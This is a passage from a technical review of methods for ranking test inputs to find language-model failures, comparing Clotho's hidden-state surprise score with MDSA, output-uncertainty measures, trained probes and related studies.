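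In the extraction task, Yoon and colleagues mixed real abstracts with ones written by GPT-4o. Text from a language model tends to be predictable, so the correlation may partly reflect a difference between the real and synthetic abstracts. The same could be true of *Clotho*'s good results on this task, because hidden states probably also differ between the two kinds of abstract.

A tester could reverse the order for these two tasks, but would have to label inputs first to learn which tasks to reverse.

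Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, found the same weakness on longer problems. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, finance and engineering, and ranked inputs by the perplexity of the prompt, which gives the reverse of the ranking by average log-probability. Perplexity predicted wrong answers with a ROC-AUC between 0.49 and 0.54.

### How many failures come first

*Clotho*'s average ROC-AUC was 0.716, against 0.655 for MDSA. Yoon and colleagues report that 80.4% of the first hundred inputs failed when ranked by *Clotho* and 73.1% when ranked by MDSA. Averaging their results for individual tasks gives slightly lower figures, 79.6% and 72.4%, and random order gives 38.5%. They did not report ROC-AUC or failure@N for the fixed mixture, so *Clotho*'s advantage over its closest rival is unknown on the measures that matter most to a tester.

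The table averages the three models for each task.

| Task | ROC-AUC, *Clotho* | ROC-AUC, MDSA | failure@100, *Clotho* | failure@100, MDSA | failure@100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding odd numbers | 0.80 | 0.68 | 98.6 | 75.1 | 56.7 |
| Finding syntax errors | 0.78 | 0.70 | 88.9 | 87.0 | 63.0 |
| Correcting misspelt words | 0.76 | 0.77 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 17.4 |
| Repairing JSON | 0.75 | 0.64 | 89.6 | 85.8 | 33.3 |
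| Extracting model names | 0.75 | 0.66 | 63.6 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| Fixing GitHub typos | 0.69 | 0.70 | 91.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Sorting news articles | 0.61 | 0.56 | 51.3 | 62.3 | 20.5 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.61 | 0.53 | 75.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |

The results for single models vary more. *Clotho*'s ROC-AUC ranged from 0.905 for syntax errors with Gemma to 0.571 for parts of speech with Mistral, which is only a little better than guessing.

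ROC-AUC and failure@100 favour different scores on four of the eight tasks. On news article sorting, MDSA had a lower ROC-AUC than *Clotho* with every model but put more failures in the first hundred inputs: 59.9 against 52.0 with Gemma, 64.9 against 52.0 with Llama, and 62.2 against 49.8 with Mistral. On misspelt words and GitHub typos, *Clotho* had a slightly lower average ROC-AUC than MDSA but put more failures in the first hundred.

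The most extreme case is MDSA on parts of speech with Mistral, where the ROC-AUC was 0.508. Yoon and colleagues write that both scores separate passing from failing inputs significantly on every task and model, but their p-value for this case is 0.21. Even so, 91.5 of the first hundred inputs ranked by MDSA failed, against 28 in random order. This is probably because a few very unusual sentences almost always fail, while MDSA orders the rest no better than chance.

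Those few sentences barely affect ROC-AUC because it weights every pair of inputs equally. Mistral fails on about 4,750 of the 14,900 sentences left after labelling. Moving 64 more failures into the first hundred raises ROC-AUC by less than 0.01, but it more than triples the number of failures a tester would find by labelling those hundred. Failure@N is therefore the better measure for choosing between scores when a tester can label only a few sentences, and ROC-AUC is suitable only when the tester can label a large part of the pool.

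A tester builds only one reference set, so they may also find fewer failures than the averages over ten repetitions suggest. When Gemma extracted model names, *Clotho* found an average of 45.3 failures in the first hundred inputs, with a standard deviation of 17.6. Random order found 33.9, so *Clotho* can easily do worse than no ranking with an unlucky choice of reference set. MDSA averaged 27.0 here, which is worse than random order. For most other combinations of task and model, *Clotho*'s standard deviation was below ten.

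Failure@N also counts every failing input equally, even if they all reveal the same weakness. In the syntax-error task, a developer learns less from a hundred missing brackets than from a few examples each of missing brackets, wrong keywords and unclosed quotation marks. Yoon and colleagues suggest choosing surprising inputs near different components of the mixture, or fitting separate densities to different kinds of failure. They tested neither, so the number of distinct problems represented in the 80.4% is unknown.

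### Related results from other groups

Mondorf and colleagues used a method similar in design to *Clotho*. They generated 1,000 versions of each of 300 word-problem templates, in which the names and numbers can change but the solution stays the same. For each template, they took 200 versions that the model answered correctly as the reference set. They recorded hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the model, as *Clotho* does, but averaged them over the tokens of the answer. The score was the Mahalanobis distance, as in MDSA.

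With Llama 3.1 8B, this distance had a ROC-AUC of 0.80 on school mathematics, 0.78 on engineering and 0.74 on finance. These results support using correctly handled inputs as references, and extend the idea to problems that take several steps. But the model has to write its answer first, so the results are not evidence that the prompt alone is enough to predict failure. The task is also unusually narrow, because all correct answers to one template follow the same steps.

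A much simpler comparison did nearly as well without using hidden states. Mondorf and colleagues counted the tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn an answer into the most similar correct one. This count scored 0.78, 0.76 and 0.70 on the same three datasets.

The score also guided a search for hard versions of a problem, instead of ranking existing ones. The models' accuracy fell up to five times as far on the versions found this way as on randomly chosen ones. The search keeps the logic of the problem fixed, so even the hardest versions remain relevant to the task.

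*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested the older scores, LSA, DSA and MDSA, on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code. These scores work here as they do for images because the tester has the training data and a fixed list of classes. The table gives the failures among 200 inputs chosen with DeepEST, a sampling method that uses the score to favour risky inputs but also picks some at random.

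| Task | Random | DSA | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pieces of code do the same thing? | 40.6 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 72.7 |
| What shortcuts did the programmer take? | 79.8 | 119.3 | 105.6 | 108.4 |
| Does the code have a security flaw? | 77.0 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 70.6 |

Surprise helped on two tasks but not on the third, finding security flaws. The models for that task were only 46% to 69% accurate on a yes-or-no question. This fits Kim and Yoo's suggestion that training data make a poor reference set for a model that has barely learned them.

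### Using a small model to rank inputs for a closed one

A tester can't record the hidden states of a model that runs on its owner's private servers. Yoon and colleagues therefore used the three open models to rank inputs for GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They checked the results with 2,000 queries to each closed model.

When inputs were ranked by surprise, an average of 42.5 of the first 100 failed on the closed models, compared with 18.7 in random order. Of the first 500, about 156 failed, compared with about 95 in random order. The research group COINSE called it surprising that the rankings carried over to the closed models at all.

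Ranking inputs by surprise did worse than random order over the first 500 inputs in only two of the 72 combinations of task, open model and closed model. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Task | Ranking from | Tested model | Failures in first 500 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misspelt words | Gemma | Claude Haiku | 187.4 | 58.5 |
| Finding syntax errors | Gemma | GPT-4o mini | 321.2 | 179.0 |
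| Adding odd numbers | Llama | GPT-4o mini | 242.1 | 103.3 |
| Adding odd numbers | Gemma | GPT-4o mini | 103.4 | 103.3 |
| Repairing JSON | Llama | GPT-4o mini | 26.4 | 14.9 |
| Repairing JSON | Mistral | GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Repairing JSON | Mistral | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9.8 | 15.9 |

Both bad cases involve Mistral and broken JSON. Mistral fails on 69% of these inputs and GPT-4o mini on about 3%, so GPT-4o mini handles most of the inputs that Mistral gets wrong. The few inputs that GPT-4o mini gets wrong were mostly outside the region where Mistral tends to fail. Averaged over all tasks and closed models, the first 500 inputs in Gemma's rankings contained 166 failures, compared with 155 for Llama's and 146 for Mistral's. Gemma also has the highest pass rate on all eight tasks, so the most accurate open model is probably the best choice for building a ranking. It can still fail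 on some tasks, though. Gemma's ranking of the odd-number lists was no use for finding GPT-4o mini's failures, while Llama's worked well.

Rankings can transfer between models for two reasons. Some inputs, such as a long list of numbers, are hard for any language model. Others fail everywhere because the answer key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B both failed on about 38% of the GitHub typos, but on the broken JSON Gemini failed on only 3% and Gemma on 21%. The GitHub data probably contain faulty answer keys, which would produce this pattern. Part of the success on that task may therefore come from finding bad test data, which is useful but is different from finding faults in the model.

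Yoon and colleagues did not compare the transferred ranking with the more direct method of running the small model on every input and testing the closed model first on the inputs where the small model fails. This takes more computation than recording hidden states, but running a small model takes little. For tasks with known answers, the method also doesn't require fitting a mixture or choosing a layer.

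### Reasoning models, long answers and agents

All eight tasks have short instructions, and none of the three open models writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Yoon and colleagues say the hidden states might look different in reasoning models.

A score computed at the end of the prompt can only predict failures that are already likely at that point. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures are already likely by then. They gave hard mathematics problems to two reasoning models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. For each wrong answer, they restarted the model several times from each of many points in its reasoning and recorded how often it still reached the right answer.

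More than half of the wrong answers were "capability gaps", where the model almost never succeeded from any point in its reasoning, including the start. A score computed before generation could in principle find these inputs. In the rest, the model had a reasonable chance at the start. It either lost that chance at a particular step, usually late in the reasoning, or still had it at every point checked and went wrong anyway. A score computed at the last token of the prompt comes too early to reflect these mistakes.

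Even a small classifier trained on hidden states recorded during the reasoning missed many of these mistakes. Subhnil and colleagues trained it to predict whether the final answer would be right. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated the answer as probably correct in 81% of the cases where a single step had ruined the attempt.

Failures can sometimes be predicted before generation even when the answer is long. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used hidden states at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests, on 444 programming problems. The paper also found that prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, and removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states to check that they contained something more. Yoon and colleagues did not include length as a baseline. Longer lists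 are harder to add and longer files are harder to search, so some of *Clotho*'s success on those tasks may come from prompt length, which a tester could measure by counting tokens.

Failures of agents are even harder to predict, because an agent takes many steps and the results of its tools keep changing the information it has to work with. An agent may fail because the task is too hard or because one run went badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates these two causes by comparing runs of the same task. It records the hidden state after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and compares predictions based on that state with predictions based only on the length of the run so far. *Clotho* would need a similar test before a team could rely on it for agents, since a ranking of starting prompts can reflect only how hard the tasks are.

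### When failures are rare

The open models in the *Clotho* study date from 2023 and 2024, and they failed on 38.5% of inputs on average. Most of these tasks would be easy for the leading models of late 2026. When failures are rarer, testing the top-ranked inputs finds fewer of them, even if the ranking separates passing from failing inputs equally well.

Suppose a score with *Clotho*'s average ROC-AUC of 0.716 ranks a pool of 10,000 inputs, and the scores of passing and failing inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If 30% of the inputs fail, the first 100 inputs in the ranking contain about 79 failures. If only 1% fail, the first 100 contain about 6, which is still six times as many as random order would give, but the tester also has to check about 94 correct answers.

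In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured a similar effect with a different kind of score. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each and kept those that produced no unsafe reply. A classifier then ranked these prompts by their wording and meaning, and 150 further runs showed which could fail.

| Model | Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | The same, in the top tenth of the ranking |
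|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 3.8% | 7.1% |

The ranking found fewer failures in the model that failed less often, and its advantage over random choice was also smaller, at 1.87 times compared with 2.54 times. Two models are too few to show that rarer failures caused the smaller advantage.

The same experiment shows a problem with the pass label. About 7.5% of Qwen's replies were unsafe in both the short and the long test, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 in the short test to 1,554 in the long one. If a model fails on an input once in a hundred runs, it has a 90% chance of not failing in ten runs, so even a rule that required ten correct answers would usually label that input a pass.

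Rare failures also affect *Clotho*'s setup. It would have plenty of passing references, which helps it estimate the density, but its check on the number of PCA dimensions would have almost no variation to predict. In a random set of 500 references with a failure rate of 1%, about five would fail and most of the others would have nearly perfect records. A team would do better to fix the number of dimensions in advance and use the saved effort to add known failures to a separate test set, to check whether *Clotho* ranks them near the top.

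## Surprise compared with output uncertainty and trained probes

*Clotho* scores an input before the model answers it, and fits its density only to inputs that the model handles correctly. A score computed after the model answers can also use signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among ten answers to the same input. A classifier trained on both failing and passing inputs can learn which inputs the model gets wrong, instead of inferring this from how unfamiliar they are.

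### Scores computed from the answers

Two of these scores can be computed from a single answer. Token probability is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Token entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each step. Both scores also react to uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "The total is 25" and "It adds up to 25" although both are correct.

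Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Yoon and colleagues generated ten answers per input and used a smaller language model to group the answers that mean the same. If a share q_g of the answers falls in group g, then

semantic entropy = −Σ q_g log q_g

Suppose a model answers the same sum ten times, giving 25 seven times, 27 twice and 29 once. The semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten answers are 27, the entropy is zero even if 27 is wrong, so the score can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

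Output-state variance also needs several answers. The tester records the hidden state of the last token in each of the ten answers, calculates the variance of each entry across the answers, and adds up the variances. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar measure, EigenScore, which measures how far hidden states diverge across sampled answers.

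### How *Clotho* compares

The table gives the Spearman correlation of two scores with the share of correct answers. Higher values are better.

| Task | Gemma, *Clotho* | Gemma, output variance | Llama, *Clotho* | Llama, output variance | Mistral, *Clotho* | Mistral, output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding syntax errors | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Adding odd numbers | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
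| Extracting model names | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Repairing JSON | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Correcting misspelt words | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fixing GitHub typos | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Sorting news articles | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
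| Average | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Output-state variance was the best of the five scores on six of the eight tasks for Llama and on five for Mistral. For Gemma, *Clotho* and semantic entropy were each best on three tasks and output-state variance on two. Token entropy and token probability were not best on any task for any model. Over all tasks and models, the average correlation was 0.45 for output-state variance, 0.37 for *Clotho*, 0.35 for semantic entropy, 0.26 for token entropy and 0.17 for token probability.

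Yoon and colleagues call *Clotho*'s performance comparable to that of the output-based scores. That is fair for semantic entropy, but not for output-state variance on Llama, where *Clotho* averages 0.38 and output-state variance averages 0.60. *Clotho*'s lead on Gemma depends on one task, syntax errors. Without that task, *Clotho*'s average falls to 0.37 and that of output-state variance rises to 0.39.

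*Clotho* was the best score for finding syntax errors with all three models, and the output-based scores were nearly useless. One possible reason is that disagreement between answers indicates failure only if the model is consistent when it is right. Suppose a model always gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer. Semantic entropy is zero if the model is never right or always right, and highest if it is right half the time. So on a task where the model rarely succeeds, its answers vary most on the inputs it sometimes solves. Mistral fails on most of the syntax-error inputs and odd-number lists, and output-state variance has a negative correlation on both. This can't be the full explanation, because Mistral also fails on most of the JSON inputs, where the correlation is 0.63.

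*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, however, that density scores had until then done much worse than trivial baselines in selective generation, where a system withholds its least certain answers.

### Computing and labelling costs

The scores differ in what the tester must supply. The table uses the settings of the *Clotho* study, and the last row describes a classifier trained on hidden states from the prompt.

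| Score | Answers for each ranked input | Labelled inputs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | 1 | none | token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | none | text of the answers |
| Output-state variance | 10 | none | hidden states |
| *Clotho* | none | up to 500 | hidden states |
| Trained classifier | none | passing and failing | hidden states |

Yoon and colleagues report that recording the prompts' hidden states took a few minutes, while generating the answers for a whole test suite took several days. That comparison excludes the time needed to generate the 5,000 answers used to label *Clotho*'s references.

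The output-based scores also don't require checking whether answers are correct. If a program can check the answers, a tester who has already generated ten for every input can count the failures and doesn't need a ranking. If people have to judge the answers, the 5,000 judgments *Clotho* needs may cost more than generating ten answers for every input in the pool. *Clotho* is therefore most attractive when the model is slow or expensive to run and the reference answers are cheap to judge.

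### How much the failures overlap

Yoon and colleagues also checked whether different scores find the same failures. On four tasks with Llama, they took the inputs that failed at least eight of ten runs and checked which of them *Clotho*, output-state variance and token entropy ranked in the top quarter. Only 5.7% to 15% of these failures were in the top quarter of all three rankings. On the task of adding odd numbers, 22.3% of the failures were in the top quarter only in *Clotho*'s ranking.

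Together, the three scores covered at least 55.7% of the failures on each task. Three unrelated random rankings would cover about 58%, because each failure would have a 42% chance of falling outside all three top quarters. The random rankings would all agree on about 1.6% of the failures, which is less than the real scores do.

The low overlap is also partly a result of the cut-off. If half of all inputs are frequent failures, the top quarter can hold at most half of those failures, even with a perfect score. A test of whether the scores complement each other would have to combine them and count the failures found with the same number of labels. Yoon and colleagues suggest combining them but report no such test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes one way to combine such scores, HUQ, which converts a distance between hidden states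 and a probability-based score to ranks before merging them.

### Learning from failures as well as passes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden state. A linear probe for failure gives each entry of the hidden state h a weight and calculates

chance of failure = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + … + w_d h_d + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that labelled failures get high values and labelled passes get low ones. *Clotho*'s 500 references already include both labelled failures and labelled passes. At the study's average failure rate, 500 randomly chosen references would include about 190 failures, and *Clotho* would leave all of them out of its density.

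The difference matters because the best possible ranking depends on two densities. If f_pass and f_fail are the densities of passing and failing inputs at a hidden state, then

log odds of failure = constant − log f_pass + log f_fail

The term −log f_pass is the surprise score, so ranking by surprise alone is ideal when failing inputs are spread evenly over the space. If failing inputs cluster, ranking by surprise alone leaves out useful information.

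Suppose hidden states have one dimension, where passing inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failing inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. Inputs at −2 and 2 are equally surprising, but the one at 2 is far more likely to fail. Surprise has a ROC-AUC of 0.86, while a linear probe, which learns that failing inputs tend to have higher values, has 0.92. The task of correcting misspelt words on Llama resembles this example, so a probe would probably do better than surprise on it.

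Now suppose failing inputs have a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 3, so they scatter on both sides of the passing ones. Surprise has a ROC-AUC of 0.80. A linear probe has 0.50, because failures are equally likely in either direction. A nonlinear probe could learn this pattern, but it would need more labels.

### Which method should win

The number of failures in the labelled set probably matters most when choosing between surprise and a trained probe. If 1% of inputs fail, 500 random labels contain about five failures, which is too few to train a probe even in ten dimensions, but surprise can estimate a density from the other 495. When Mistral adds odd numbers, however, only about 49 of 500 references pass, so surprise uses a tenth of the labels, while a probe would use all of them.

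Surprise should also do better than a trained probe on new kinds of failure. In the shifted example, a probe trained on failures around 2 would rate an input at −5 as very safe. Surprise would rank it near the top, which is right if the input belongs to a type of failure that nobody has labelled yet, but wastes effort if the input is unusual without being a failure.

With many labelled successes and failures, a probe should outperform surprise as long as new inputs resemble the labelled ones. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, because none of their baselines is a probe trained on the same references. The comparison would take little extra work, since the hidden states and labels already exist. Their idea of fitting separate densities to different kinds of failure would supply the missing f_fail.

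Relative Mahalanobis distance is a compromise that needs no labelled failures. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* explains, it takes an input's ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts its distance to a broad collection of general text, so that an input doesn't score highly just because it is unusual compared with text in general.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* They modelled how a language model's neurons change from one layer to the next on multiple-choice questions. They fitted one version to questions the model answered correctly, one to questions it got wrong, and one to the ratio between the two. For Llama, the ROC-AUC was 0.804 for the correct-answer version, 0.810 for the wrong-answer version and 0.812 for the ratio version. For Qwen3-8B, the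 values were 0.810, 0.814 and 0.829.

Leaving out failures reduced performance only slightly here, but all three versions had a final step that learned from both labels, on a training set of almost 100,000 questions. The results therefore don't show that a score can work without any failing examples.

Dakhmouche and colleagues also compared a probe with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The probe did better for all four models. For Llama, its ROC-AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.829 for semantic entropy. The probe used activations recorded while the model answered the question and then judged its own answer, so it needed at least as much compute as one full generation.

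### Predicting failure from the prompt

Two studies from 2026 trained probes on hidden states recorded before the model writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks, and the model solved 40.1% of them at the first attempt. It standardised the last prompt token's hidden state, reduced it with PCA, and fitted a linear classifier. The average ROC-AUC was 0.881 over 50 random splits, each with about 355 tasks for training and the rest for testing.

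That is fewer labels than *Clotho* uses, and a higher value than its average of 0.716. But the two figures come from different tasks and models, and the programming tasks range from easy to hard, which makes them easier to rank than inputs that all require the same kind of work.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested several models on mathematics and code. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, they predicted whether the most common of five answers to a mathematics problem would be right.

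| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe, ROC-AUC | Word frequencies, ROC-AUC | Prompt length, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe became less reliable as the model reasoned for longer, which fits the idea that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reach or lose the right answer after the prompt ends. A small neural network recovered most of the loss at high reasoning effort, with a ROC-AUC of 0.76, so the hidden state may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe misses. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the share of correct answers on another set of mathematics problems, the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort, with a Spearman correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. Neither result shows how a surprise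 score would behave.

### Prompt length and wording

A probe may partly be measuring prompt length. In the study of code correctness, removing the linear effect of length from the hidden states lowered the probe's ROC-AUC from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. Most of the probe's performance therefore does not come from length.

What a probe learns may still come from the prompt's wording. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which are based on how often each word appears in a prompt, with more weight on rare words. On problems from the same programming benchmark, this classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for three smaller models, while the linear probe had 0.81 to 0.91. Much of what a probe learns about these tasks could therefore be available without the language model's hidden states.

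Prompt length can even outperform the linear probe. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered mathematics problems once each, length had a ROC-AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. A fair test of *Clotho* would include both length and word frequencies as baselines.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. Broadwater and Broadwater looked for prompts that only occasionally produce unsafe replies, and one method they tried was ranking the prompts from longest to shortest. The longest tenth contained 1.64 times as many of these hidden failures as a random tenth for Gemma, but only 0.82 times as many for Qwen.

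Their study shows how well a tester can find new failures using known ones, without any hidden states from the tested model. They used a separate model to represent each prompt's meaning and found its 20 nearest neighbours among prompts that had already been run five times. Ranking prompts by the share of neighbours that had failed found 2.31 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.82 times as many for Gemma. Their trained classifier did only slightly better. The neighbour ranking is almost the reverse of surprise, because a prompt ranks highly when it is close to failures instead of far from passes.

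### What hidden states add to the answers

Once a model has answered, its hidden states are worth recording only if they contain information that the answers don't. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* tested this by combining the prompt, the answer's text and format, its token probabilities and its agreement with repeated answers into one classifier, then adding a probe's score. One task was to recall the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions.

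| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Used alone, hidden states worked best on the recall task, but they added almost nothing there because the made-up number was enough to reveal the error. They added more on multiple choice. For Llama, the gain in ROC-AUC fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the classifier could also use the model's full explanation.

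These hidden states came from the answer, not the end of the prompt, so the results don't measure what *Clotho* would add. They do show why *Clotho*'s correlation alone isn't enough to determine whether it is worth combining with output-based scores.

### Choosing inputs for other purposes

*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's overall accuracy from a selected set of labeled inputs. It records hidden states before the first output token, reduces them with PCA and divides the inputs into clusters of equal size. It then labels more inputs from clusters where the results vary more. Within a cluster, it picks inputs whose confidence scores, taken together, resemble those of the whole cluster.

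The final estimate weights each cluster by its size. If 6,000 inputs are in clusters with 90% accuracy and 4,000 are in clusters with 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%.

AcTracer had the smallest error in 26 of 32 combinations of model and task. It beat the one competitor, out of five, that uses LSA to guide the sampling in 30 of the 32. On school mathematics with Llama 3, the LSA method's error was more than five times AcTracer's. Surprise is thus a poor guide for this purpose, even with a correction for uneven sampling. The main comparison leaves out plain random sampling, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on it.

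*Evaluation and Improvement of Test Selection for Large Language Models*, by Quan, Wen and colleagues, shares *Clotho*'s aim of finding failures. They tested nine methods on four classification tasks but excluded surprise adequacy because they considered it too difficult to compute for models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Clotho* has since avoided that difficulty by using one hidden state per input.

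Most of the methods in their study rely on a confidence that the model includes in its answer. Margin, the gap between the two highest stated probabilities, did best on average. If a model gives three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the margin is 0.3, and the tester labels the inputs with the smallest margins first. Averaged over labelling budgets from 10% to 90% of the inputs, margin had a test relative coverage of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for DeepGini and 0.57 for random choice. TestRank reached only 0.64, even though it trains a neural network on up to 200 labelled inputs covering both outcomes.

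DeepSeek-Coder's stated confidence averaged 94.6% when judging whether two pieces of code do the same thing, but its answers were right 69.4% of the time. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on that task fell into four narrow ranges, which left many inputs nearly tied. Quan and colleagues therefore averaged the confidence over ten slightly altered versions of each prompt. This raised the coverage of the highest stated probability from 0.70 to 0.76 but required ten more runs per input.

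Testers can also select inputs for diversity, which needs neither hidden states nor confidence. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly picked the input farthest from those already tested, using 46 prompt templates with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The most successful distance measures how much smaller two texts become when compressed together instead of separately. It raised APFD by 7.24% on average, or from about 50 to between 53 and 54. Results varied widely by task. APFD was 82.6 on a task about following directions, compared with 48.3 for random order, but 40.1 on one about coloured objects, where random order reached 48.6. A distance based on the texts' meaning gave no significant improvement overall.

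The same study tried an early form of *Clotho*'s reference set. The program measured distance only from inputs that had passed, so it no longer avoided inputs close to known failures. This raised APFD on 32 of the 46 templates, but by only 0.96% on average. Yoon and colleagues argue that several similar failures can help a developer recognise a pattern. In one task, GPT-4o repeatedly mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings because the text mentioned places. A developer who wants as many different failures as possible would do better to keep the failing inputs in the reference set.
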